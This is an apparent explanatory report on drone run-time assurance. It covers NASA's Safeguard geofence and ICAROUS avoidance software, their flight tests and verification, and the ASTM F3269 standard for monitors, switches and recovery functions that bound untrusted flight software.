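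They used a fixed landing buffer to account for wind. From the two falls, they estimated that each knot of wind adds about 0.57 metres to the horizontal distance of a fall from a height of 30 metres, or 8.6 metres at the competition's limit of 15 knots. They then ran simulations that varied the drag by 20% and the wind speed by 2 knots in either direction. The longest horizontal distance in the simulations was 22.5 metres, about 10 metres more than the distance calculated without drag or wind, so they chose a buffer of 10 metres.

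This is a reasonable setting for the competition but weak evidence about strong wind. The setting extrapolates from measurements at 6 and 8 knots to about twice that wind speed. The simulation also assumed a steady fall, which, according to the report, does not represent a drone that has just lost power. Geuther and colleagues recommended further flights to test the new settings. Outside NASA, Stevens and Atkins proposed an algorithm that sizes the buffers from the aircraft's performance and environment (*Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*).

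### What two successes can establish

Two successes in two attempts say little about how often termination would fail. If each termination has the same probability p of failing, and one result does not affect the other, the probability of two successes is (1 − p)². The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78.

The two tests are therefore compatible, at this level of confidence, with a failure probability as high as 78%. A system that failed three times out of four would still pass both tests about once in 16 tries. The proofs, the earlier flights and experience with wire cutters all suggest that Safeguard fails less often than that.

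| Terminations, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 2020 team also made eight flights in which Safeguard sent the terminate signal without cutting power to the motors. The signal lit a lamp in six flights and fired a cutter on a spare wire in the other two. Including the real terminations, the signal worked in ten out of ten flights, which gives an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. The eight additional flights provide no evidence about where an aircraft lands after termination.

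The team also flew only 4 hours in total, over 48 flights. Even if Safeguard had no faults in that time, the 95% upper bound on its fault rate would be about 0.75 per hour.

Destroying large numbers of drones was impractical, so Dill and colleagues used a simulator that can repeat a termination many times under different conditions. Simulation can explore far more cases than flight tests, but its results depend on how well it models a falling drone. Measured falls are needed to check that model, and the 2020 report supplied two.

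### Hardware and fixed-wing aircraft

Most of NASA's assurance work went into the software. In 2016 Dill and colleagues acknowledged that several of the prototype's commercial components had no reliability estimates. A year later Young and colleagues wrote that they had put little effort into making the hardware rugged. Even correct software cannot send a terminate signal if vibration has broken a connector or the processor has overheated. Estimating how often Safeguard as a whole would fail requires failure rates for these parts and for the cutter or relay.

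Fixed-wing aircraft were part of NASA's flight-test plan, but the detailed results in these papers all come from multirotors. The 2016 paper includes a simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft losing power at 80 knots and a height of 400 metres. NASA's 2022 notice nevertheless describes Safeguard as applicable to both types. It also claims that Safeguard "substantially outperforms" built-in geofences, although none of the NASA papers reports a side-by-side test. Safeguard's independence is a good reason to expect better performance, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

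### Safeguard after 2020

NASA had planned to hold its competition in Hampton, Virginia, in August 2020, but had postponed it by the time Geuther and colleagues published their report that September. The organisers had also moved the competition from a stadium to a larger site at a speedway, and the team had not flown any tests with the new boundary. Because of the postponement, NASA missed a chance to see how outside teams would install and use Safeguard, which was one of the competition's aims.

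NASA offered to license the technology to companies while its patent was still pending, as Unmanned Airspace reported in *NASA seeks companies to commercialize its Safeguard no-fly zone technology*. NASA repeated the offer in March 2022 and April 2024, with responses to the 2024 notice due by April 2025. That notice still allowed for an exclusive licence, so NASA had probably not granted one for the whole technology by April 2024. A company could have held a non-exclusive licence without the notice mentioning it.

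Several of Safeguard's original designers continued to develop the idea, and in February 2025 NASA received a patent for *Assured Geo-Containment and Conformance Enforcement System for Air, Ground, and Marine Vehicles*, which extends the approach beyond aircraft. A patent does not show that anyone has built or tested the design. Neither the patent record nor the licensing notices identify a licensee or a routine user, so it is unclear whether Safeguard had entered commercial service by 2026.

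## What does ICAROUS add, and what independence does it give up?

Safeguard can warn an autopilot or end a flight, but it cannot steer. ICAROUS is NASA software that works out how to avoid a conflict, which is a predicted breach of a limit, such as entering a stay-out region or getting too close to another aircraft. It then has the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. If the crop-spraying drone were heading for the farmhouse, ICAROUS would send it around the house, then let it resume spraying.

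According to NASA's *A Brief Introduction*, part of the ICAROUS user guide, most small commercial autopilots have only enough computing power for control and navigation. ICAROUS therefore runs on a second onboard computer, called the companion computer. ICAROUS has no flight controls of its own and depends on an autopilot such as ArduPilot or PX4 to carry out its commands.

### The parts of ICAROUS

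NASA began developing ICAROUS in a project on managing low-altitude drone traffic. *ICAROUS* (Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, 2016) described the first version. *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems* (Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) described a second version, which divides the work among separate programs.

These programs exchange messages through the core Flight System (cFS), a framework that grew out of spacecraft software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each program publishes its results on a shared software bus, and any other program can subscribe to them. The geofence program can publish a predicted breach, for example, without its code specifying which programs will use it. Engineers can add a function without rewriting the rest, but the programs' combined behavior becomes harder to predict.

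The geofence program uses a NASA library called PolyCARP. Like Safeguard, it uses ray casting. It also predicts whether the aircraft will enter or leave a region if it continues in a straight line. The algorithms can handle moving regions, because NASA had already used them to keep aircraft away from bad weather.

A second library, DAIDALUS, deals with other aircraft. It defines a volume of space and time around a pair of aircraft, which are "well clear" of each other while they stay outside it. DAIDALUS calculates which headings, speeds and altitudes would lead to a violation within a set time. If headings from 340 to 40 degrees would cause a violation, the drone could turn to 45 degrees. NASA first wrote DAIDALUS to advise the remote pilots of large unmanned aircraft, but ICAROUS selects a manoeuvre and commands it without waiting for a pilot.

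The path planner finds longer routes around regions and traffic. Its methods include A*, which searches a grid for the shortest route, and RRT, which grows a tree of possible routes from randomly chosen points. The planner assumes other aircraft will hold a constant velocity, so a new route may become unsafe if one of them turns suddenly.

Decision logic chooses which predicted conflict to resolve first, based on each one's severity, the time until it happens and the point after which the aircraft can no longer avoid it. The logic ignores commands from mission programs, such as one that controls spraying, until no conflicts remain.

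### From a predicted breach back to the mission

Suppose the crop-spraying drone is flying at 8 m/s towards the stay-out region around the farmhouse, which is 80 metres ahead, and the operator has set ICAROUS to look 10 seconds ahead.

1. The autopilot reports the drone's position and velocity, and an interface program publishes them on the software bus.
2. The geofence program extends the drone's path in a straight line, finds that it will enter the region in 10 seconds, and publishes the conflict.
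3. The decision logic puts this conflict above the spraying mission and asks the path planner for a new route.
4. The planner finds a route around the farmhouse that also avoids other regions and any known traffic.
5. ICAROUS sends commands to the autopilot in MAVLink, a common message format for drones, and the autopilot flies the route.
6. The monitoring programs keep checking. When the drone can return to its mission without a new conflict, ICAROUS guides it back and the spraying program resumes control.

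Balachandran and colleagues call a route like this a strategic resolution because it can take several limits into account. A monitoring program can also offer a tactical resolution, a simple manoeuvre that prevents one conflict but may cause another. For example, a sharp turn away from the farmhouse might take the drone towards a neighbour's aircraft.

The operator also has to choose where the drone rejoins its route. Flying to the next waypoint may leave part of the field unsprayed. Returning to where the drone left the route avoids this gap but takes longer. For power-line inspection, Consiglio and colleagues proposed returning to the last section the drone had inspected.

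NASA tested rerouting at its Langley centre with a flight plan that deliberately passed through two road intersections marked as stay-out regions. Balachandran and colleagues report that ICAROUS detected both conflicts and took the aircraft around each intersection. The autopilot was working normally, so the flight did not test how ICAROUS responds to a faulty one.

### What NASA has proved

NASA used PVS, the theorem prover that it also used for Safeguard, to verify the core algorithms in PolyCARP and DAIDALUS. The 2016 design arranges such algorithms so that ICAROUS can also use software that nobody has verified:

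- A verified detector finds a conflict.
- A verified resolver calculates the range of safe manoeuvres.
- An unverified optimiser picks one that suits the mission, perhaps the one that uses least battery.
- A verified check confirms that the choice meets the safety criteria.

If the optimiser fails to produce an answer, ICAROUS can use any manoeuvre from the resolver's range, which applies the Simplex idea on a small scale.

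As with Safeguard, the proofs do not show that the algorithms' inputs are correct. They also do not cover the software around the algorithms, so they cannot rule out that the decision logic does not use a correct manoeuvre or that the autopilot fails to fly it. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues wrote in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) that it was not yet practical to fully verify a system as complex as ICAROUS.

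### The ISAAC flight tests

Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues (2019), in *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations*, tested whether ICAROUS could keep a drone away from other aircraft. In these tests, called ISAAC, an eight-rotor DJI S1000 carried ICAROUS on a companion computer and flew at 10 m/s. It encountered either a Tempest, a small fixed-wing drone flying at 20 m/s, or a Cirrus SR-22, a piloted light aeroplane flying at 100 knots. The two aircraft approached each other head-on or at right angles, and the other aircraft did not give way to the S1000.

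The team set ICAROUS to keep either 1,000 or 2,000 feet of horizontal separation by turning at a constant height. A run counted as a loss of separation if the aircraft came closer than that, even with no danger of collision. The planned paths never crossed, so the aircraft would have stayed apart even if ICAROUS had done nothing.

| Intruder | Head-on closing speed | Runs | Losses of separation |
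|---|---|---|---|
| Tempest drone | 30 m/s | 16 | 0 |
| Cirrus aeroplane | 60 m/s | 26 | 16 |

Sixteen successes in 16 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 17%, if every run had the same chance of failing. The Cirrus results look much worse, but the team attributed 15 of the 16 losses to the test site and the chosen settings. The operators had to keep the drone in sight, so some encounters began when the aeroplane was already too close. These runs provide little evidence of how ICAROUS would perform with an early warning.

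The settings divided 20 seconds between two quantities. The alerting time is how long before a predicted well-clear violation ICAROUS starts to manoeuvre. The time threshold enlarges the well-clear volume when aircraft are closing quickly. It uses modified tau, an estimate of the time to closest approach that comes from the collision-avoidance system on airliners. For a head-on encounter at distance r, with required separation D and closing speed c, it is

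τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c).

With a separation of 2,000 feet (610 metres) and a closing speed of 60 m/s, a rough calculation gives these results:

| Alerting time | Time threshold | Distance when the turn starts | Time to closest approach | Sideways travel at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0 s | 1,810 m | 30 s | 302 m |
| 10 s | 10 s | 1,580 m | 26 s | 263 m |
| 0 s | 20 s | 1,455 m | 24 s | 243 m |

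In the 2,000-foot tests, the planned paths were already 1,000 feet apart, so the drone had to move about another 1,000 feet (305 metres) sideways. The calculation leaves out both the time the drone needs to turn and the time it gains because turning lowers the closing speed. Even so, it may help explain why the team found that alerting time mattered more than the time threshold. They reported that 2,000 feet with a 20-second alerting time worked in every encounter they tried, although that was only five runs.

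The remaining loss had a different cause. The drone had reached 10 m/s when it unexpectedly slowed to 0.53 m/s, possibly because of a fault in the autopilot. The Cirrus was 1,147 metres away and 21 seconds from its closest approach when ICAROUS searched for a manoeuvre. No turn would work at the drone's reduced speed. DAIDALUS found changes of speed and height that would have worked, but the decision logic could not yet use them. By the time ICAROUS found a usable turn, only 16 seconds remained, and the aircraft passed 231 metres apart.

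So the verified algorithm had found a way out, but unverified software around the algorithm could not use it. The drone's slow speed, which ICAROUS had not commanded, had caused the problem.

ICAROUS also depended on radio reports from the other aircraft. Both intruders carried ADS-B, a transmitter that broadcasts an aircraft's position about once a second. The drone's receiver picked up more than 90% of the Tempest's messages at full power and more than 95% of the Cirrus's. Heavy vibration sometimes coincided with gaps in reception of up to 10 seconds. In 10 seconds, an aircraft closing at 60 m/s gets 600 metres nearer. To avoid an aircraft without a transmitter, ICAROUS would have needed radar, a camera or another sensor.

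### Checking the software between the algorithms

NASA has tried two ways of checking the parts of ICAROUS that its proofs don't cover. One is to monitor them during flight with small programs, which the Monitoring ICAROUS project generates from written requirements. Dutle and colleagues described the project as work in progress.

An operator starts in FRET, a tool for writing requirements in a restricted form of English. The project's example says, in effect, that in flight mode the aircraft shall always be more than 250 feet horizontally or more than 50 feet vertically from an intruder. FRET turns the sentence into a logical formula:

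always (in flight → (horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50)).

Another tool, Ogma, translates the formula into input for Copilot, which generates the monitoring program in C, a language common in flight software. Ogma also generates the code that connects this program to the ICAROUS software bus.

To write a requirement in the restricted English, the operator must settle details that ordinary English leaves open. Dutle and colleagues first describe the setting as avoiding aircraft by 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically, but the formal requirement uses "or". If an intruder is 300 feet away at the same height, the aircraft meets the requirement with "or" but violates it with "and". A monitor that checked the "and" version correctly would still raise false alarms.

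These monitors alert the operator to a violation but do not correct it, so they are not run-time assurance on their own. They also take their data from ICAROUS, so an error in that data can affect both the monitors and ICAROUS. Adding a requirement means generating and installing new code before the flight, whereas operators normally change only the settings.

The other approach is model checking, in which a program explores every possible behaviour of a simplified model of the software. In 2024, Humphrey and Muñoz's *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* applied the model checker Spin to the decision logic, which by then consisted of handlers for tasks such as take-off and landing. Each handler has a trigger condition, and only the highest-priority one runs at any time.

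The developers already knew that the handler for starting the flight plan did not start by itself after take-off, and they had added code to run it manually. The study found three faults, each of which came to light after the researchers had corrected the one before:

- The handler was waiting for the mission's status to change to "flight", but nothing ever changed it. The model went round in circles without making progress.
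- Once the handler could start, it kept restarting and sending the same flight plan again.
- When landing took priority, the software marked the flight-plan handler as finished without running its closing steps.

None of these faults was in the geofence or detect-and-avoid algorithms. All three concerned how the decision logic started and stopped its handlers.

The researchers put their corrections into an experimental version of ICAROUS, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic-monitoring program, which the model did not include. The model also left out geofences and assumed that the programs run one after another, as they do in NASA's fast simulations. On an aircraft they run at the same time, and Humphrey and Muñoz note that timing differences occasionally cause tests to fail. The study therefore found real faults but did not show that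 the flight version is free of them.

### How much independence is left

| | Safeguard | ICAROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Its own unit | A companion computer |
| Position data | Its own sensors | Usually the autopilot's data |
| Limits | Fixed before the flight | Can change during the flight |
| Other aircraft | Does not detect them | Avoids those it detects |
| Response to a conflict | Warns, then ends the flight | Has the autopilot fly a manoeuvre |
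| Can act after the autopilot fails | Yes, with a separate termination mechanism | No |

ICAROUS keeps some independence because its companion computer keeps running if the autopilot's processor crashes. But ICAROUS cannot move the aircraft if the autopilot has stopped responding. If it also takes its position from the autopilot, a GPS error can give both the wrong position. When the autopilot itself has failed, P(G | A) in the earlier arithmetic is close to 1, so ICAROUS adds little protection against that kind of fly-away.

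ICAROUS is much more useful when the autopilot works but has bad instructions. A pilot may enter a route through a stay-out region, or another aircraft may appear in the way. Safeguard would bring the drone down before it entered the stay-out region unless the autopilot or the pilot responded to its warning, and it would do nothing about the other aircraft. In the Fire Scout incident, ICAROUS could have helped only if the faulty flight software had still accepted commands from another computer.

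### Using the two systems together

NASA planned to combine Safeguard and ICAROUS. In the 2016 design, Safeguard sends its boundary warnings to ICAROUS, which searches for a route that avoids the boundary. If the aircraft does not respond or is about to cross a boundary, Safeguard ends the flight independently of ICAROUS. Most conflicts should then lead to a detour, and the aircraft should crash only if ICAROUS or the autopilot fails.

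This arrangement leaves a gap when limits change during a flight. If a rescue helicopter arrives and the traffic-management service sends ICAROUS a new stay-out region, Safeguard will not stop the drone from entering it, because Safeguard uses only the limits loaded before take-off. Letting Safeguard accept updates during flight would close the gap but would also expose it to false or corrupted messages.

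NASA later tested Safeguard with a different decision layer. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ranks three responses: land immediately, fly to an assigned landing place, or hover. The team first made 61 flights in which the system only recorded its choices, then 54 in which it commanded the autopilot. If the drone's predicted fall would cross a boundary, the autopilot received a command to land immediately.

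As in the 2017 Langley tests, the response was a controlled landing instead of a power cut, so these flights did not test Safeguard's ability to act alone. The simple ranking makes the response easy to predict. For example, if the radio link and satellite navigation fail together, the drone lands where it is because it cannot safely navigate to an assigned landing site.

NASA was cautious about relying on ICAROUS in its own operations. *Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023) describes how Langley would fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The plan relied on ground radar, trained crews and agreed procedures to keep aircraft apart, with ICAROUS as a backup if the humans failed. It also required an independent device that could cut off commands from the onboard autonomous systems before they reached the flight controls. In F3269's terms,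 NASA was treating ICAROUS partly as a complex function that something else had to limit.

### ICAROUS in 2025 and 2026

In late 2023, NASA flew several drones at Langley beyond visual line of sight and without visual observers, after getting approval from the FAA and NASA's own safety reviewers. ICAROUS provided the detect-and-avoid function. Staff followed the flights from a control room.

Public development of the software had slowed by August 2024. The project's code page, NASA's *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems (ICAROUS)*, still listed a January 2022 version as the current release, and the last change to the code was in April 2023. Humphrey and Muñoz were still using ICAROUS in simulation in 2024, for a NASA project on future air-taxi traffic.

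Parts of ICAROUS have lasted better than the whole system. NASA's software catalogue entry *Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)*, still online in 2026, describes DAIDALUS 1.0 as the reference implementation for DO-365, an industry standard for detect-and-avoid systems on large unmanned aircraft. The catalogue also still offers a software bridge, described in *CRoss-Application Translator for Operational Unmanned Systems (CRATOUS)*, that lets OpenUxAS use some of ICAROUS's functions. OpenUxAS is the Air Force Research Laboratory's software for surveillance missions with one or more unmanned aircraft.

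The catalogue entry for ICAROUS shows only that the software is available. NASA's user guide calls it "a research in progress", and there is no public evidence that a regulator has certified it or that a commercial operator uses it routinely.

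## What does ASTM F3269 require?

ASTM F3269 sets general rules for aircraft in which trusted components limit an untrusted one. ASTM International, which develops voluntary technical standards, first published it in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It specifies four trusted components, a way to calculate the conditions in which they can protect the aircraft, and requirements for the whole design. It sets no maximum failure rate or reaction time, because these depend on the aircraft and its task.

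A company that uses F3269 turns the standard's general requirements into specific ones for its aircraft, writes them into the aircraft's specification, and checks that the finished aircraft meets them. For the crop-spraying drone, a general requirement to define safe bounds might become a list of field corners and a ceiling of 400 feet. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Some important statements are only recommendations, including the one on separating the trusted components from the rest.

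### The components

ASTM applies the term "complex function" to any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance. A neural network qualifies, but so does an ordinary commercial autopilot whose maker has no development records to show. The complex function normally controls the aircraft, and four kinds of assured component limit what it can do:

- The input manager checks incoming data before the other assured components use it.
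- The safety monitor watches for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state, meaning a condition within acceptable limits.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or a recovery function, as the monitor directs.
- The recovery function supplies commands that keep the aircraft in a safe state. A design may have several.

The input manager makes two kinds of check. Data conditioning removes or marks values that cannot be right, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. Dynamic consistency checking compares independent measurements, using a model of how the aircraft moves. If a drone's GPS receiver reports a jump of 50 metres in a tenth of a second while its accelerometers show steady flight, at least one sensor is wrong, though each reading might look plausible alone. ASTM blurs the difference by giving a range check on compass data as an example of consistency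 checking, although a range check would not catch this kind of disagreement between sensors.

The safety monitor can check the complex function's commands, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. Checking the commands lets it reject a dangerous turn before the aircraft begins it. Checking the aircraft's position, as a geofence does, also lets it detect when wind is pushing the drone off course, even if the autopilot's commands look reasonable.

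If the monitor reads the complex function's commands, they must first pass through the input manager, so that malformed data cannot corrupt the monitor. This requirement was a late addition. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) described the new edition in their paper *ASTM F3269* while ASTM members were still voting on it. In the draft they described, the commands went straight to the monitor, and the working group was debating whether to reroute them.

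At any moment, the monitor must select exactly one source of commands, and the switch must take that selection only from the monitor. A design with several monitors therefore needs a way to settle disagreements. For example, one monitor might recommend landing because the battery is low while another recommends climbing because there is a tree below. ASTM requires an arbitrator, logic to choose between such recommendations, and a priority scheme for choosing among recovery functions. It suggests picking the function with the lowest-risk outcome but does not prescribe a method. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration as a subject for further research.

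### Bounds, thresholds and the four scenarios

The run-time assurance system must keep the aircraft within the predefined bounds. If the aircraft crosses them, the system has failed, whatever the cause. The monitor therefore has to act earlier, at the trigger threshold. ASTM calls the conditions within the threshold the nominal region and those between the threshold and the bounds the recovery region.

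Suppose that a drone must stay below 120 metres. It is climbing at speed v, the system takes t seconds to react, and the recovery function can slow the climb at a rate a. If the designer adds a safety margin m, the threshold must be this far below the ceiling:

v × t + v²/(2a) + m.

With v = 4 m/s, t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and m = 3 m, the distance is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 metres, so the monitor must act at 111 metres. If the drone were climbing at only 1 m/s, the monitor could act at about 116 metres. F3269 allows thresholds that vary in this way, as Safeguard's do, but ASTM warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

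The standard describes four scenarios, all starting with the complex function in control and the aircraft in the nominal region. The examples here use the 111-metre threshold.

| Scenario | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | The aircraft stays within the threshold, and the complex function keeps control | The drone levels off at 100 m |
| b | The aircraft crosses the threshold, a recovery function brings it back, and the complex function resumes control | The drone climbs past 111 m, descends to 105 m and continues its mission |
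| c | A recovery function keeps the aircraft within the bounds but cannot return control | Rising air holds the drone at 115 m |
| d | The recovery function cannot keep the aircraft within the bounds, and the system has failed | Stronger rising air carries the drone past 120 m |

Scenario d can happen even if no component breaks, because a working recovery function may be too weak for the conditions. Scenario c counts as safe operation but may not last. A drone stuck at 115 metres will eventually run out of battery, so it may need to switch from holding its height to another recovery function, such as a parachute. ASTM requires the monitor to support such switches.

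### Calculating coverage

Run-time assurance protects an aircraft only where a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can resolve it. ASTM calls these conditions the system's coverage and gives a formula for them:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

Each D is a set of operating conditions. D_RF1 contains the conditions that the first recovery function can handle, and D_M1 contains those in which the first monitor can detect a problem. Union (∪) combines sets, so a condition needs to be in only one of them. Intersection (∩) keeps only the conditions that are in both sets. The designer must establish each set through design-time assurance, so a parachute that usually opens within 30 metres does not count as covering that height until tests or analysis confirm that it does.

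In an invented example, a drone operates from the ground up to 120 metres. Its only recovery function is a parachute that needs 30 metres to open. Its monitor uses a laser height sensor, which works up to 100 metres, to detect an uncontrolled descent. The designer then adds a backup controller that can land the drone from any height up to 40 metres, and later a second monitor that measures height by air pressure.

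| Design | Recovery functions cover | Monitors cover | Coverage of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute and laser monitor | 30–120 m | 0–100 m | 30–100 m |
| Backup landing controller added | 0–120 m | 0–100 m | 0–100 m |
| Pressure monitor added | 0–120 m | 0–120 m | 0–120 m |

The parachute alone leaves every take-off and landing unprotected. The backup controller protects them, but above 100 metres the drone still has no monitor to trigger its parachute. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the designer must either fill such gaps or forbid operation there, so a company that did not want a second monitor could lower the drone's maximum altitude to 100 metres.

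Coverage can also come in separate pieces. If the backup controller worked only up to 20 metres, the drone would have coverage from 0 to 20 metres and from 30 metres upwards. The drone would have to cross the gap on every flight, but ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage.

Height alone is not enough to describe the drone's condition. If a motor fails at 10 metres, the parachute has no room to open, and the backup controller may need all the motors to land. The table shows 10 metres as covered because it leaves out the type of fault. The designer would have to treat "10 metres with a failed motor" as a separate condition, which would not be covered.

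A similar problem can be missed when using the formula because it does not match monitors with recovery functions. At a given height, the only working monitor might detect motor failures while the only available recovery function handles autopilot failures. Both sides of the formula would include that height, but the system could not deal with either fault. Nagarajan and colleagues' written conditions avoid this by requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* recovery function. A designer who used the formula without that condition could overestimate the coverage.

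### Assurance, timing and switching

Designers must develop the assured components to the level the aircraft's specification requires. They determine that level by considering how much harm a failure of the complex function could cause. Nagarajan and colleagues say the components must have the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. Aviation levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. If an autopilot would need level A, the monitor, switch and recovery function that limit it need level A too. This is demanding for a geofence because NASA's studies classed its failure as catastrophic.

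In return, the manufacturer can use parts that it could not otherwise certify, such as automotive components with a long service history but no aviation records. It may also be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. An upgrade could still invalidate the coverage calculation. For example, if the designer had assured the recovery function only up to 8 m/s, a new autopilot that flew the drone at 12 m/s would take it outside that coverage.

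ASTM requires designers to measure or calculate every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. These include the time to detect the problem, choose a recovery function, start it, switch to it and complete the manoeuvre. In the 120-metre ceiling example, an overlooked delay of one second would let the drone climb another 4 metres, more than the 3-metre margin.

Switching must not cause a harmful jolt. Suppose the autopilot is holding a drone level with 60% motor power when the monitor switches to a recovery function that starts at 20%. The drone would drop suddenly and might hit something before the recovery function could stabilise it. One way to prevent this is to start the recovery function from the autopilot's last safe command and change the power gradually.

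The standard also requires designers to ensure that failures of the assured components are detected and handled, since a monitor that has stopped working offers no protection. It does not prescribe a method for doing so.

### False alarms and poor complex functions

A threshold far from the bounds gives the recovery function more room, but it also interrupts more flights that were never in danger. ASTM recommends setting the threshold for an acceptable false alarm rate and putting that rate in the aircraft's specification.

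Even a very small error rate per check can be too high. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the monitor will trigger an unnecessary recovery about once every 28 flight hours. This might be acceptable if the recovery function only levels the drone and returns control, but if it cuts the motors, each false alarm could crash the drone.

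The standard also recommends preventing chattering, which is frequent switching between the complex function and a recovery function. If an autopilot keeps trying to climb to 130 metres, the monitor will take control at 111 metres, lower the drone slightly, return control and then have to take over again. A common remedy is to return control at a lower height, such as 105 metres. This slows the cycle but does not end it, so a designer might also keep the recovery function in control after several interventions. The repeated "bounces" in NASA's Langley flights resemble slow chattering.

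ASTM also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. The standard words this as a "should", so a company could ignore it and still comply with every requirement. The advice is sound, though, because a less reliable autopilot leads to more recoveries as well as more breaches. If the autopilot causes a dangerous manoeuvre on every tenth flight and the recovery function is flight termination, the company loses a drone about every ten flights.

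### People as components

F3269 allows a person to be either the complex function or a recovery function. In its main worked example, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the pilot is the complex function. The pilot is licensed, but ASTM notes that a licence does not fully address failures such as disorientation or loss of consciousness.

In other examples, the pilot is a backup. An FAA software specialist describes an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an automatic recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. In another example, a safety pilot takes over when a neural-network controller misbehaves. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this arrangement as common in flight tests of autonomous aircraft.

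These examples are hard to reconcile with the requirement that a recovery function be assured. A person too disoriented to fly safely might also be unable to rescue the aircraft. The designer must also include the person's reaction time when calculating the threshold. If a remote pilot takes 3 seconds to respond, a drone at 8 m/s travels 24 metres before the recovery begins. A remote pilot also needs a working radio link, which the operators of the Fire Scout did not have.

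### Changes since 2017

The first edition was ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). For the second, ASTM also published a marked-up comparison under the old title, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The main differences are:

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 pages | 21 pages |
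| Scope | Flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft | Behaviour of aircraft systems, possibly including those on piloted aircraft |
| Complex function | Software that is difficult to predict | Any software or hardware without accepted assurance |
| Names for the limits | "Hard" and "soft" limits | Predefined bounds and trigger threshold |
| Coverage formula | No | Yes |
| Separating the complex function from the assured components | Required | Recommended |
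| Checking each component at start-up | Required | No specific requirement |

The wider scope lets designers apply F3269 to parts of an aircraft. A company could use it to limit an engine controller without monitoring the aircraft's route. ASTM uses the term "larger system" for whatever the design protects, and the company agrees with the regulator on what that includes.

ASTM used to require manufacturers to partition the complex function from the monitor, switch and recovery function, and to consider common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once. The 2021 edition only recommends using "the concepts of partitioning and modularity", so it has no explicit rule against running the monitor on the autopilot's processor, the arrangement that makes built-in geofences vulnerable to these failures.

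The working group wanted requirements that specified the result and let designers choose the method. Strict assurance levels may still force designers to separate the components, because it is hard to show that a monitor will keep working when unassured software on the same processor could block it. The change is more worrying for low-risk aircraft, whose designers have to provide less evidence.

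The 2021 edition was still the latest in March 2026, when ASTM's *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness* listed it as active with no proposed revision. Eight of the subcommittee's other 16 active standards had one. ASTM expects a standard to be reviewed within five years of its last approval. F3269 was last approved on 15 July 2021, so a review was due by July 2026, but ASTM could reapprove the text unchanged.

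### Safeguard in F3269's terms

Safeguard predates F3269, but most of its parts have a counterpart in the standard. The pairings below are an interpretation and do not come from NASA or ASTM.

| F3269 term | Part of Safeguard | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The drone's autopilot | Close |
| Input manager | Checks on the position sources and the loaded boundaries | Close |
| Safety monitor | Calculation of the distance to each boundary | Close |
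| Predefined bounds | Hard boundary | Close |
| Trigger threshold | Terminate boundary | Close |
| Switch | Relay or cable cutter | Loose |
| Recovery function | Fall without power, perhaps with a parachute | Loose |
| No direct equivalent | Warning boundary | None |

Safeguard only loosely matches F3269's description of the switch, which chooses between two sources of commands. Safeguard's relay or cutter removes power from the motors, so nothing commands them after termination. A designer could describe "no power" as the recovery function's output, but then the switch and the recovery function would be almost the same device.

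Termination with a cutter is also permanent. ASTM says the monitor "shall" support a return from the recovery function to the complex function, which is impossible once the cutter has severed the power cable. Elsewhere, the standard allows for cases where returning control is not possible or desirable. The 2017 edition was clearer because it explicitly allowed a "terminal" recovery function that keeps control until the flight ends.

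An example in the 2021 edition, taken from a German Aerospace Center (DLR) study of low-altitude cargo flights called ALAADy, supports the more permissive reading. As Nagarajan and colleagues describe it, a run-time assurance system keeps the aircraft away from a populated area by enforcing a geofence and ending the flight if the aircraft violates it. DLR, like NASA, treats the loss of the aircraft as acceptable when the ground below is nearly empty. A crashed drone can count as in a safe state only if the designer defines acceptable limits by where it lands and whom it might hit.

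Safeguard's warning has no direct equivalent in F3269 because it goes to the autopilot, which is the untrusted component. If the autopilot turns away, the flight continues, but in a safety case under F3269 the designer could count only the termination, not that turn, as an assured recovery. The same applies when ICAROUS receives the warning and plans a detour, unless the designer can assure both ICAROUS and the autopilot that flies the route.

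The published evidence for Safeguard has several gaps when judged against the standard's requirements. Some of the hardware lacks reliability figures, which makes it difficult to show the necessary level of assurance. The Tarot drone also accelerated more than expected when it lost power. Designers must control switching effects like this, or at least allow for them in the distance to the hard boundary.

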